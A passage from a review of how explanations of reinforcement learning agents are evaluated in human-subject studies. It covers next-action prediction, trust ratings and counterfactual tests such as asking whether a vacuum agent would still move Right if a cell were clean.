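Only the videos helped participants with every goal. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which participants could recognize because its rewards were negative. Participants who rated their own understanding higher did not get more answers right with any of the four types of explanation. With descriptions of the next action, more confident participants were less often correct.

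The two types of explanation that look ahead did better than the two that cover only the next action. This is mildly encouraging for causal chains, which also look ahead, but the poor result for expected rewards shows that looking ahead is not enough.

Trust ratings are harder still to interpret. Madumal and colleagues expected that people who understood the agent better would trust it more, but they found no significant differences in participants' confidence in the agent or in how reliable, predictable and safe they found it. They suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft II player. If it isn't, a good explanation should have lowered people's trust. Zhang and colleagues' experts gave trust ratings between 4.0 and 4.75, and one said that the directed links increased their confidence, although incorrect links would have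 directions too. A better test would give people a good agent and a bad one, and measure whether the explanations help them trust the right one.

### Tests that fit causal explanations

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation and use ratings as a supplement. They accept next-action prediction as one such measure, citing Madumal and colleagues, but list several weaknesses. People may be able to guess the action. An agent can take thousands of actions while pursuing a goal, so predicting one reveals little about its strategy. The test also can't be used with explanations that mention the next action, because they would give away the answer.

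Among the alternatives they describe are:

- identifying the agent's overall goal, or its goal for the next few actions;
- finding a change to the state that would make the agent act differently;
- completing a task together with the agent, measured by the score, the time taken or how often the two get in each other's way.

Several studies use tests other than predicting the agent's next action, although *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still combines that task with a satisfaction survey. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), 147 people in one study and 50 in another had to identify what different agents preferred, with a bonus for each correct answer. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 70 people who were not AI experts. The trial mainly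 tests whether explanations help people recognize what in the agent's surroundings caused it to fail, which is much closer to what someone would need an explanation for in practice than predicting the next action is.

Asking people to identify the agent's goal is a poor test of causal chains, because the chains end with the goal. A participant who reads that the agent wants more destroyed enemy units only has to repeat it. Asking what would change the agent's choice is a better test, because a chain through the environment doesn't contain the answer. A researcher could show people the chain from Right to the dirt in cell 2, then ask whether the vacuum would still go Right if cell 2 were clean. Most people would presumably say no, which is correct for the careful vacuum and wrong for the careless one. None of the three studies of causal explanations included a question like this, so they could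 not detect whether an explanation had misled people about the policy.
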